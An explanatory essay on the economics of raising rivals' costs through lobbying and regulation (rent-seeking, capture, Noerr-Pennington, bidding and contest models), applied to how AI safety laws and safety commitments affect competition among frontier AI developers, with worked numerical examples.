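# Political strategies for raising rivals' costs and their effect on AI safety competition

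## What it means to raise a rival's costs through politics

Raising rivals' costs is a business strategy in which a firm profits by increasing its competitors' production costs, whether or not they leave the market. A firm can do this privately, for example by bidding up the price of a scarce input, or through government, since a law, a procurement rule, a lawsuit or an election can raise costs for one company but not another. Economists developed the idea in the early 1980s, using shops and coal mines among their examples. Since 2023 people have argued over it in connection with the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some of these companies have asked governments to regulate their industry in the name of safety.

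Suppose a large maker of gas heaters already fits every heater with a shut-off valve, and its smaller competitors do not. The large firm backs a law that makes the valve compulsory. Its own costs don't change, but each competitor now pays, say, $10 more to make a heater, so the competitors raise their prices, make fewer heaters, or both. The large firm can then charge a few dollars more, or sell more heaters at the old price. Buyers pay part of the added cost through higher prices. The valve may also prevent fires, and we can't tell from these costs alone whether the law is a good one or why the large firm wanted it.

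Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this kind of move with predatory pricing, the older worry of antitrust law, in which a firm cuts prices until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing is an awkward plan. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim, and gets it back only if the victim leaves and prices later rise. A cost increase works at once: the rival cuts its output, and the predator gains in price or market share without giving anything up first. It is also harder to undo, which makes the threat more believable. The predator need not even escape the cost. In one of their examples an industry-wide wage contract raised costs for everyone, but for small firms that relied on labor more than for big ones that relied on machines. (Whether the sponsor of such a rule comes out ahead depends on how far the market price rises compared with its own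 average cost.)

### Rent and rent-seeking

A firm that wins a rule like the valve law earns what economists call a rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a firm or resource in its present use. The reference site Econlib gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 and would stay in the job for anything over $130,000. The other $20,000 is rent. The term "rent-seeking" covers only spending resources to obtain rents through political decisions, so it includes lobbying for a tariff but not asking an employer for a raise.

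The idea came from Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. Studies kept finding that monopolies and tariffs cost society very little because they left out the money people spend fighting over them. Theft works the same way. A burglary only moves property from one person to another, but the burglar buys cutting torches and the householder buys locks, and all of that spending goes into a transfer. If a steel company spends $1 million on lobbying for import restrictions, it may well come out ahead, but the spending doesn't produce any steel.

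Anne Krueger introduced the term "rent-seeking" in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which describes how firms competed for valuable import licenses in countries that rationed imports. Where officials gave out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they did not need. Where officials used their own judgment, firms paid for trips to the capital, hired officials' relatives, or bribed the officials themselves. Krueger put the rents from government controls in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, and those from Turkish import licenses in 1968 at about 15 percent of gross national product. These figures measure the value of the rents, and she did not estimate how much people spent competing for them.

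Krueger also remarked that most people who seek rents do not see themselves as doing so. Similarly, an AI company executive can fully believe a safety argument and still run a company that profits when policymakers accept it.

Some lobbying gives regulators useful information. *A Theory of Rent Seeking with Informational Foundations* (Lagerlöf, 2006) models firms that compete for a monopoly license by gathering evidence of their own efficiency and showing it to a regulator. In the model, more competitors produce more evidence and often a better choice, so the extra spending can be worth it. Firms still tend to spend too much, because the winner collects the whole monopoly profit while society gains only the difference between a good license-holder and a bad one. This seems to matter for AI regulation, since developers know things about their models that legislators do not.

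### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the broader suspicion that a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. The idea is usually traced to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, which held that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and generally works mainly for its benefit. Stigler argued that a powerful industry would seek rules rather than cash because every newcomer would claim a share of the cash, whereas a rule can keep newcomers out.

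One of Stigler's examples is the conflict between railroads and trucking. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one station and did not compete. It is hard to see how road safety would explain the difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where highways were better, and where longer railroad hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railroads.

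The general pattern is weaker evidence than the Texas rule. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that states with long railroad hauls may have had fewer people, and that heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads. They also note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", that industries often fight new regulation and lose, and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests where a rule might serve both. A reply to Stigler that ProMarket published for the article's fiftieth anniversary argued the reverse of his thesis, that industry generally does not acquire regulation and that what regulators believe about the consequences matters a great deal.

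Richard Posner's criticism is more useful for AI. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), he doubted that "the industry" was a single party. He observed that national and local airlines wanted different things from the same regulator, and that capture theory gave no way to tell which of them the regulator would favor. Raising rivals' costs involves this kind of split, since a rule can leave an industry as a whole worse off and still benefit one firm in it.

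Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described how such rules find enough support to pass. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they profit when legal sellers are closed. The Baptists supply the public reason for the law, and neither group needs to meet the other or pretend anything. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", which seems fair, since it explains how a coalition can form but cannot show that a given supporter is a bootlegger.

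### Why US law usually permits it

In the United States, antitrust law mostly offers no remedy when a company raises a rival's costs through politics, because of a line of Supreme Court cases known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

In Pennsylvania in the 1950s, a group of railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign against long-distance trucking, partly by placing its material under the names of apparently independent groups. The governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads, and the truckers sued. The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose in lobbying was to destroy the truckers as competitors, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). The Court reasoned that when a valid law restrains trade, the government that passed it is responsible, and that citizens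 must be free to tell the government what they want. It added that people with money at stake supply much of the information on which governments act, and that it was "neither unusual nor illegal" to seek laws that help oneself and hurt one's competitors. The Court thought the use of front groups was unethical but held that it made no difference under antitrust law.

The *Pennington* case of 1965 extended the rule to the executive branch. As the FTC's *Enforcement Perspectives on the Noerr-Pennington Doctrine* (2006) recounts, a miners' union and a group of large mines had asked federal officials for a higher minimum wage at companies that wanted to sell coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency. The Court held that joint lobbying is lawful under the antitrust acts even when the lobbyists intend to eliminate competition. The wage example in Salop and Scheffman comes from this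 case.

This protection has an exception for shams. In *California Motor Transport*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1972, large trucking companies were accused of repeatedly opposing smaller competitors' license applications, whatever the merits. Later decisions distinguished between seeking a particular outcome from a government process and using the process itself to hurt a rival. A company that objects to a rival's license because it wants the license refused keeps its protection, but it loses that protection if it objects only to burden the rival with delay and legal bills. In 1993 the Court set a two-part test for lawsuits. A suit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win, and the litigant intends to use the process itself as a weapon, so a bad motive alone is not enough.

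The protection also does not cover manipulation of a private standards body, even one whose standards legislatures usually copy into law, or a boycott that competitors stage to put pressure on a government. The FTC's staff would withhold it from companies that deliberately mislead an agency outside the political arena. They cite Union Oil, which allegedly told California's air regulator that anyone could use its research on cleaner gasoline for free while it pursued patents on the technology. The FTC put the potential cost to the state's drivers at over $500 million a year. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *No “Sham,” No Foul*, its account of a Utah ruling that favored mattress companies, that courts have rarely applied such a fraud exception.

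The doctrine applies regardless of who has the better cause. It protects both an AI company that lobbies for an expensive safety law and a competitor that urges officials to stop buying from that company. Other areas of law govern what the officials may then do.

### Frontier developers and safety commitments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety central to its public identity, which is largely why it appears on both sides of the argument. Competition among developers is close. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites research in which the technical lead passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. It also reports that quality-adjusted prices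 have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to bear a cost or refuse business for the sake of safety. The most visible cost comes from delay. For example, if a company expects a new model to bring in $10 million a day and holds it back for 30 days of testing, it gives up to $300 million in revenue, depending on how much its customers keep spending on the older model. A competitor may also release something better in the meantime. Testing takes staff and computing power away from product work. And a company that promises not to sell its models for some purpose loses contracts with customers who want them for that purpose, perhaps to a competitor that made no such promise.

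Safety commitments can also be profitable if customers or recruits value them. They also change how much a company stands to lose from regulation. A law requiring all developers to test their models at length would cost little for a developer that already does so, and a good deal more for one that doesn't. This is true whether the company adopted the tests out of conscience or self-interest, so an outsider can infer very little about its motives from its support for the law.

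### Two opposite charges

Some critics charge that safety-minded developers use regulation to burden their rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen made this charge early, comparing calls for AI regulation to Prohibition, with its true believers and its profiteers (Fortune, 2023). Reason, a libertarian magazine, said much the same of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI systems. The R Street Institute compares safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition. It grants that many of them are sincere, but says the result is the same as if industry had lobbied directly, with compliance costs falling hardest on small firms and newcomers. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* goes further, arguing that the leading AI companies often write regulation.

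The incentive is real enough. But the R Street essay on capture argues almost entirely from incentives, and it names no AI rule that a developer obtained in this way. Much also depends on how legislators draft a rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed regulation that would apply only to companies above a certain annual spending on AI research or computing power. A threshold like that would spare small firms and put the cost on the largest developers, including any that had lobbied for it. (Andreessen's firm invests in technology startups, so the critics have interests of their own.)

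The opposite charge is that rivals or officials use politics to punish safety-minded developers. On this view, a company that publicly promises to refuse certain business becomes a target, and its opponents can respond with lost contracts, hostile election spending or investigations. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is the usual example. Officials would not necessarily need a new law to do this. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) describes an "off the books" system in which the major AI companies keep national security officials informed of their progress, knowing that an alarmed official could bring on formal and stricter rules. The post presents this as a way of enforcing safety standards, but officials with that much informal leverage could presumably use it for other ends.

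Both charges could be true, of different episodes or even of the same company in the same year. Telling which charge applies requires asking the same four questions in every case.

1. Who acted, and was the actor a competitor? An official who cancels a contract is not a rival in the market, though a rival may have asked for the cancellation.
2. Whose costs rose, and of what kind? A fee paid once, a higher cost on every unit sold and a lost customer do different things to prices. The sponsor's own costs belong in the count too.
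3. Did a competitor gain? A gain can be a windfall to a company that did nothing to bring it about. And if nobody gained, the episode may have been costly and unfair, but it did not work as a strategy of raising rivals' costs.
4. Was the safety commitment the reason? This is usually the hardest to answer, because a company that makes unusual promises may also have political enemies, awkward contract terms or a product that someone simply did not want to buy. The best evidence is a comparison: how the same official or competitor treated a similar company that had made no such promise.

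## When a costly rule profits the firm that supports it

The heater company gained from a compulsory valve because its own costs did not change, but most rules cost their sponsor something too. Salop and Scheffman worked out how large that cost can be before the rule stops being profitable for the sponsor, using a standard model of an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms. The dominant firm is large enough to set the price. The fringe firms take that price as given, and each produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The dominant firm supplies the rest of what buyers want at that price.

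### The profit condition

Suppose customers buy 1,000 heaters a day at $100 each, 400 from the large firm and 600 from the small ones. If the price rises 1 percent, to $101, customers want 10 fewer heaters (1 percent) and the small firms make 12 more (2 percent).

Now a new rule adds $1 to the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more heater. At a price of $100, they now make what they used to make at $99, which is 12 fewer heaters. If the large firm keeps making 400, there is a shortage of 12 heaters, which pushes the price up. Each $1 increase shrinks the shortage by 22 heaters, because 10 buyers drop out and the small firms make 12 more heaters. The price therefore rises by 12/22 of a dollar, or about $0.55.

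The large firm now takes in about $218 a day more on its 400 heaters. If the rule costs it nothing, it keeps all of that. If the rule raises its average cost (total cost divided by the number of units) by 30 cents, it keeps about $98. If the increase is 60 cents, it loses about $22 a day and would have done better to oppose the rule.

The derivation of the general version uses three numbers. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The fringe's elasticity of supply, f, is the percentage by which its output rises for the same price increase. The dominant firm's share of the market is s.

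1. The dominant firm sells x = D(p) − S(p), where D is market demand at price p and S is the fringe's supply.
2. A rise of ΔMC in the fringe's marginal cost cuts its supply at the old price by S′ × ΔMC, where S′ is the extra output that a one-dollar price rise brings from the fringe.
3. With x unchanged, the price must rise by an amount Δp that closes this gap. Writing D′ for the sales lost per dollar of price, (S′ + D′) × Δp = S′ × ΔMC.
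4. In terms of elasticities, S′ is (1 − s) × f × Q/p and D′ is e × Q/p, where Q is total sales. Q/p cancels, which leaves Δp = ΔMC × (1 − s)f / ((1 − s)f + e).
5. The dominant firm's profit is (p − AC) × x, where AC is its average cost. At unchanged output, profit rises if Δp is larger than the increase in its average cost, ΔAC.

Putting the last two steps together gives the condition:

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + e / ((1 − s)f)

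In the heater market e is 1, f is 2 and s is 0.4, so the threshold is 1 + 1/1.2, or 1.83. The rule pays if it raises the small firms' marginal cost by more than 1.83 times as much as it raises the large firm's average cost. The result depends a good deal on the market:

| Market | Threshold | Price rise per $1.00 of fringe marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1, f = 2, s = 0.4 | 1.83 | $0.55 |
| Demand less elastic (e = 0.5) | 1.42 | $0.71 |
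| Demand more elastic (e = 2) | 2.67 | $0.38 |
| Fringe more responsive (f = 10) | 1.17 | $0.86 |
| Dominant firm larger (s = 0.8) | 3.50 | $0.29 |

In the last row, a firm with 80 percent of the market gets a smaller price rise from each dollar of cost it imposes on its rivals, because they produce so little of the total that their cutbacks hardly affect the price.

The condition is sufficient for a profit but not necessary, because the dominant firm can also change its output afterward, and a rule that narrowly fails the condition at the old output may be profitable at a new one. These output changes also make the rule's wider effects hard to predict. Salop and Scheffman (1986) showed in *Cost-Raising Strategies* that the price can even fall if the rule makes the fringe much more responsive to price, which limits the dominant firm's ability to charge more. Fringe profits can rise or fall,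 and so can total welfare, since output may move from high-cost producers to a lower-cost one.

### Bidding for a rule

A sponsor still has to get the rule adopted over the objections of the firms it hurts. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) asked which rules a sponsor would want given that opposition.

The price of a good depends on the cost of the most expensive units the market needs. Suppose some factories can make a heater for $60, others for $80, and the last few that the market needs for $100. The price is $100. A rule that adds $5 to the cost of each $60 heater reduces its maker's profit by $5 and leaves the price unchanged. A rule that adds $5 to the cost of each $100 heater raises the price to $105, provided buyers still want all the heaters. Every other producer then gains $5 a heater, and the makers of the most expensive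 heaters still break even.

Every firm in an industry can gain from a rule that makes production more expensive, if the rule raises the cost of the last units more than the average cost and the higher price doesn't reduce demand too much. A group of small producers can gain even from a rule that raises only their own costs. None of them would cut output alone, because the others would keep producing, but the rule leads them all to cut it, as a cartel agreement would. A dominant firm can't profit in this way because it already controls its own output.

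Newcomers are the best target. An established firm has already paid for its factory and earns a return on it, so it will spend heavily to stop a rule that threatens that return. A company that has not yet built anything has much less to lose. But its output would bring the price down just as much, which makes keeping it out, in the paper's phrase, a "better buy". (A company that doesn't exist yet also can't hire a lobbyist.)

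Whether a rule passes then depends on how the government decides, and Salop and colleagues considered three possibilities. A government captured by the sponsors adopts any rule that benefits them. A government that responds to the higher bidder adopts a rule only if the sponsors gain more than the opponents lose, since each side would spend up to the amount it has at stake. A government unwilling to hurt any producer adopts a rule only if both sides gain.

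If the heater rule costs the large firm nothing, that firm gains $218 a day and the small firms lose about $271, so only a captured government would adopt it. If demand were half as elastic, the large firm would gain about $282 and the small firms would lose about $176, so the rule would also win an auction. The small firms would gain too only if the extra cost fell mostly on the last heaters they make. For example, if the rule added $1 to the cost of those heaters but only 40 cents to the average cost, and the price rose by 55 cents, the small firms would gain about 15 cents per heater. Buyers lose in all these cases, about $545 a day in the original one. Salop and colleagues assumed that buyers were too scattered to take part.

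The sponsor's choice of rule also depends on how much it must spend to win. In one of their examples, a sponsor can choose between a rule that brings it 100 and costs its rivals 80, and another that brings it 90 and costs them 50. If a believable threat to outspend the rivals is enough, the sponsor picks the rule worth 100. If it must actually spend as much as they stand to lose, that rule leaves it with 20 and the milder one leaves it with 40. Sponsors therefore lean toward rules that do less damage to competitors when lobbying is expensive. In the extreme case, the sponsor chooses the rule that a cartel of the whole industry would choose. That result depends on the strong assumption that both sides organize equally well, even though every small firm is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. Real lobbying is also closer to a contest in which spending more only improves the odds of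 winning.

A dominant firm may even back a rule that permanently raises its own marginal cost. Its rivals fear that it will cut prices once the rule is in place, and a higher marginal cost makes that less likely, so they have less reason to fight the rule. A company's willingness to pay for a rule is therefore not proof of public spirit. Salop and colleagues thought the theory was most useful for ruling out rent-seeking, which is a poor explanation for a rule that could not plausibly raise the price by more than it raises the sponsor's own costs. A rule that could raise the price by that much is not necessarily explained by rent-seeking, since it can serve both its sponsors and the public.

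### When compliance costs are fixed

So far the rule has added something to the cost of each unit. Most of the work that AI safety laws are likely to require is different. Testing a model before release, writing up the results and paying an outside auditor cost about the same whether the model goes on to answer a million questions or a billion. These are fixed costs. (A rule that made companies run a second model to screen every answer would raise marginal cost, but it would be a different kind of rule.)

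In the dominant-firm model, a fixed cost doesn't affect price as long as every competitor stays in the market, because it doesn't change competitors' marginal cost or how much they supply at a given price. If mandatory testing imposed only a fixed cost and no competitor left, a developer that lobbied for it would pay for its own tests without earning any more revenue.

That changes if a competitor leaves the market or a potential one never enters. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can profit by raising everyone's fixed costs just enough to push out one competitor, even if its own costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. The paper proves this for markets in which each departure adds more to the survivors' profits than the one before it, a condition met by most standard models of competition among a few firms.

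In a textbook model where companies choose how much to produce, each company earns $400 million before fixed costs if there are two companies, $225 million if there are three, and $144 million if there are four. Fixed costs are $150 million per company, so the market supports three companies, and each makes $75 million after fixed costs. If a law raises fixed costs to $225 million, three companies can no longer make a profit. One leaves, and the other two make $175 million each, more than double their earlier profit. The gap between price and marginal cost also widens by a third.

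The sponsor could have accepted a much worse deal. It would still come out ahead if its own fixed costs rose by anything up to $175 million while its rivals' rose by $75 million. Hviid and Olczak also found that a somewhat less efficient company can drive out a more efficient one this way. But if the law had raised fixed costs to only $200 million and all three companies had stayed, each would simply have been $50 million poorer, at the same price as before. (A rival might leave earlier than these figures suggest. If it sees a company push up costs for everybody, it can infer that the company means to stay and expects to have less competition.)

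For per-unit costs, the useful test is how a rule changes the sponsor's costs relative to its rivals'. For fixed costs, that comparison is of little use, and the better test is whether any firms left the market or stayed out of it. Hviid and Olczak warned regulators about companies that seem to argue against their own narrow interests, since they may be trying to reduce the number of competitors. The warning is fair, but a company's support for a law is still weak evidence of its motives.

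Fixed costs also underlie the complaint that AI regulation falls hardest on small firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the complaint, reports its strong form, in which companies living on venture capital must choose between complying and surviving. Even if that is right, a startup's closure raises prices only if the startup was holding them down or would have done so later. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* already allowed for the second possibility. A firm deciding whether to enter can still avoid all costs, so an increase in its average cost affects the market like an increase in marginal cost.

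*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a market in which an established developer must charge a low fee to keep its customer when it faces an active entrant, but can charge the monopoly fee once entry is unprofitable. The developer can't prevent entry when it is cheap, but at a somewhat higher entry cost it can do so by being less open with its technology. A compliance cost that newcomers must pay up front would presumably act like any other entry cost.

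### Objections to the theory

Most criticism of the theory of raising rivals' costs has focused on its use in antitrust law, particularly on a legal test that Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) proposed in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* for exclusive contracts with suppliers. A court would ask whether a company's conduct unavoidably and significantly raised its competitors' costs and, if so, whether this let the company raise its own price above the competitive level.

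In *Exclusion and Efficiency*, a 1987 reply, Liebeler objected that nearly everything in a market economy raises somebody's costs. An orange grower who builds a fence raises the costs of a neighbor who had been taking the fruit. Ford would save money if it could use General Motors' factories without permission. Someone who persuades the government to outlaw theft has, in this sense, raised rivals' costs through politics. Liebeler thought the real question was whose costs should go up, and that comparing prices with a "competitive" level can't answer it, because the competitive price depends on which rights the law protects. He also complained that the test gave too little weight to efficiency gains.

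This seems right, and it applies fairly strongly to safety rules. Other people bear the cost of accidents when the law lets developers release models that cause them, and forbidding those releases shifts the cost to the developers. Krattenmaker and Salop partly answer this objection. Their test requires harm to competition as well as to competitors, and probably few complaints would pass it. That is a good answer to the charge that the theory condemns anything that keeps rivals out, but it doesn't help much with a rule that both raises prices and prevents accidents.

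Boudreaux, in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990), attacked the mechanism itself. If a company offers a supplier $50 a unit to stop selling to its rivals, the rivals can offer $51 for the opposite promise. The bidding goes on until the supplier has all the gains, and the would-be monopolist earns no more than a normal profit. He took up three replies by Krattenmaker and Salop:

- They had argued that rivals would be outbid because consumers, who lose most from a monopoly, won't chip in to stop it. Boudreaux answered that this explains why nobody can buy out an existing monopoly. It doesn't show that equally efficient rivals would let one form.
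- They had argued that paying suppliers to leave an input unused is cheap. He answered that it is just as cheap for the rivals.
- They had argued that even a failed attempt raises everyone's costs and so the final price. He answered that the company which started the bidding pays those costs as well, and gets no edge from them.

Boudreaux's argument is about private markets with several suppliers, each of which must be won over separately, whereas a legislature is a single supplier whose laws bind everyone. His point about counterbidding still applies, and the 1984 bidding model is one way to account for it, since the sponsor in that model wins only if it has more at stake or its opponents organize badly. Companies that haven't been founded yet are the least able to organize, so his objection is weakest when a rule would keep them out. It is strongest when the rule would hurt large, established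 companies with their own lobbyists.

Scheffman, one of the theory's founders, is also one of its critics. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, he and Higgins defended the theory's logic but criticized its record. They wrote that it allows almost any outcome and doesn't help people distinguish an attack on rivals from ordinary hard competition, which also hurts rivals, so false positives are common. Scheffman recalled an FTC case against the big oil companies from early in his career. The companies' internal documents were full of worry about independent gasoline sellers and hints about shutting them out. Yet the independents were gaining market share at the time, largely because the big companies were selling them more gasoline.

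Scheffman and Higgins knew of few convincing cases of harm from purely private schemes, but they thought enforcers should give more attention to companies that misuse legal or government processes to shut out competitors. This is some support for applying the theory to politics, though they had in mind alleged deception like Union Oil's. Openly asking a legislature for a safety law is very different, and their warning about false positives applies to it at least as much. The oil case also suggests checking whether the supposed victims shrank before reading the emails.

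### Where AI developers don't fit the model

The model needs a dominant firm, and AI doesn't obviously have one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the industry's concentration index at 2,086, down from 4,558 three years earlier. A monopoly would score 10,000, and five companies of equal size would score about 2,000. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Unlike the fringe firms in the model, these companies set their own prices and watch each other. A company might still profit from a costly rule without being dominant, since even one with no power over price can gain when its rivals' costs push the market price up. But the 1.83 and the figures related to it would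 have to be derived differently.

We also don't know what elasticity of demand to use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, compared models at different prices and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Using that estimate in the heater formula, with the other numbers unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 1.05, and almost any burden on rivals would be profitable. But expensive models are also better, so the comparison probably understates how much buyers care about price. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price changes among companies that host the same model, and estimated an elasticity just above one. Buyers can switch hosts more easily than they can give up AI, so demand for the whole market is presumably less elastic than that in the short run. Less elastic demand favors the strategy somewhat, if the rest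 of the economic model holds.

The model also assumes a single product sold at a single price. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability but had under 30 percent of the traffic, so many buyers evidently don't treat the two as interchangeable. A rule that made open-weight models more expensive would therefore not raise the price of the best closed models by any simple fraction. It could have more effect on prices in the middle of the market. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which a closed developer responds to a cheap open competitor mainly by cutting prices for mid-range users, who are most tempted to leave. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a cheap open model can hold prices down even for customers who never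 switch to it. The rule also may not apply to a developer abroad.

Driving out an open-weight developer also removes less competition than driving out a heater company, because the developer's existing models stay available, some of them from more than 20 hosting companies. The market loses the models the developer would have released next.

That may be the more serious loss, because AI companies compete mainly by releasing better models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed every model version sold on OpenRouter from 2024 to 2026. A frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. Rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition accounted for almost none of it. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 70 percent a year because better models arrived, not because companies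 cut prices on old ones.

Both versions of the theory compare one settled market with another, so they are a poor guide to a market changing as fast as AI. If prices fall 70 percent a year, a rule that made AI 5 percent more expensive would set buyers back about two weeks. Prices would still fall, but slightly later, and the difference would be hard to prove. Delayed releases, which neither formula includes, could matter more than higher costs. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, a law that delayed every rival's release by four weeks would save the current leader from losing roughly a sixth of its revenue share. The effect may be smaller outside OpenRouter, whose customers switch easily, and the law would also delay the leader's own next model. Still, an equal testing period for every firm helps whichever one is ahead when it begins.

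The profit condition also assumes that the rule doesn't change demand, but safety rules may. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the businesses that build on a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and its developer invests in safety partly to charge them more. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), companies also choose both performance and safety, and regulation sets a minimum level of safety. Such a minimum could raise demand for every model if buyers had been holding back out of distrust. It could also hurt a safety-minded developer that supported it, even if compliance cost that developer little, because customers would have less reason to pay more for its models once the law had brought competitors up to the same level.

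## When a safety commitment makes a firm a target

A safety commitment raises costs only for the developer that makes it, unlike a testing law, which raises them for every developer it covers. The commitment can also give a rival or an official a way to hurt that developer, and a developer that ignores this will overestimate what the commitment is worth.

Suppose a developer publicly promises never to let its models run a power grid without a human operator on duty. Opponents can quote the promise, and competitors that haven't made it can offer utilities unattended operation. Critics can call the promise obstruction, because a supplier is telling utilities how to run their own grids, or disloyalty if the customer is a government. The developer can't quietly drop the promise, because people who chose the company for it would feel cheated.

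A safety promise probably makes a firm a target mainly when its competitors haven't made the same promise. A company that lobbies for a rule on its whole industry must follow the rule too. Project DISCO, a trade association's blog, argues that antitrust accusations appeal to companies partly because they hit a single successful rival without the "risk of blowback" that comes with general regulation. Attacking a promise that only one company has made appeals to its rivals for the same reason.

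### A contest with unequal stakes

Suppose a competitor lobbies energy regulators to bar the developer from selling to utilities, on the grounds that a supplier with conditions is an unreliable supplier. If the attack succeeds, the competitor gains $60 million. The developer loses $100 million, since some of its customers would go to other companies or buy nothing. Both sides spend money on lobbyists, lawyers and advertising. (These figures are invented too.)

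Economists often analyze such fights with a contest model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The attacker spends a and gains A if the attack succeeds, while the target spends t and loses T if it does. The attack succeeds with probability a/(a + t). The attacker chooses a to maximize A × a/(a + t) − a, and the target chooses t to minimize T × a/(a + t) + t.

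Each side keeps spending until one more dollar brings back exactly a dollar. The attacker's next dollar raises its chance of success by t/(a + t)², which is worth A times that much to it. The target's next dollar lowers the same chance by a/(a + t)², which is worth T times that much. Setting both values equal to 1 gives A × t = T × a, so the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. Solving for the amounts gives:

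a = A²T / (A + T)²

t = AT² / (A + T)²

chance that the attack succeeds = A / (A + T)

Corchón's *The theory of contests* proves that this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of budgets at which neither side would want to change its own, given the other's.

In the example, the attacker spends about $14 million and succeeds with probability 0.375. The target expects to lose $37.5 million to the attack and spends another $23.4 million on defense, about $61 million in all, while the attacker's expected gain after its spending is only about $8 million. If the promise would have been worth a net $40 million to the target without the threat, it is now worth about −$21 million.

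The developer could perhaps end the attack by dropping its promise, but it would give up the $40 million and the trust of everyone who had relied on its word. If that trust is worth more than $21 million, the developer does better to keep the promise and fight, even though it would have been better off never making it. A developer that expects this will not make the promise. This deterrent effect may be the larger one, and it would be very hard to detect.

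The target's expected cost doesn't depend much on how strongly money sways officials. Tullock's model, as Lagerlöf sets it out, represents that influence by raising each side's spending to a power, which is 1 in the example. With a power of 0.5, the two sides would spend only about $7 million and $12 million, but the attack would succeed more often, so the target's expected cost would still be about $56 million.

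A more serious objection is that officials may draw conclusions from the lobbying. *How Rent Seeking Can Promote Efficiency* (Bucovetsky and Glazer, 2003) models a government that doesn't know how much a favor is worth to the two firms that want it. The government grants the favor if one firm lobbies and refuses if both do, because heavy lobbying suggests the favor is too generous. Regulators might similarly grow suspicious if all the developer's competitors demanded its exclusion at once. One competitor working quietly would be less likely to make them suspicious.

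### What removes the threat

The developer is safer if an attacker has less to gain or finds it harder to win. In this model, the target's expected loss is T × (1 − q²), where q is the chance that the attack fails, so readers can calculate how much each change would help.

| Change to the example | Chance of success | Target's expected loss ($ million) | Value of the promise ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
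| None | 0.38 | 61 | −21 |
| A friendly official makes each attacker dollar count double | 0.55 | 79 | −39 |
| Four competitors would share the gain and don't coordinate | 0.13 | 24 | 16 |
| Courts triple the cost of attacking | 0.17 | 31 | 9 |
| Allies double the effect of the target's spending | 0.23 | 41 | −1 |
| Every competitor makes the same promise, or a law requires it | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If every competitor makes the same promise, none of them can offer the unattended version, so none gains by using the promise to attack another. Partial agreement may not help, because if all but one sign up, the holdout could take the whole $60 million. The promise may also be worth less than $40 million once customers can get the same assurance elsewhere.

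A law can have the same effect without depending on everyone's goodwill, and a critic can hardly call a company disloyal for obeying it. The developer first has to get the law passed, which in the 1984 bidding model depends on how the government weighs the sponsor's gain against its opponents' losses. In the example, a law would turn a promise worth −$21 million into one worth $40 million, so the developer would have a $61 million incentive to lobby for it even if the law did not affect market prices. To outsiders, this defensive lobbying would look much like an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

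Courts help by making an attack more expensive to win. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the contest for any number of players with different stakes and different costs per unit of effort. Each player's odds depend on its stake divided by its cost, so tripling the attacker's cost has the same effect on the odds as cutting its stake to $20 million. Slightly more than doubling the cost would make this promise worth keeping. But the model leaves out delay, and a developer that wins in court after two years may have lost its customers within the first year.

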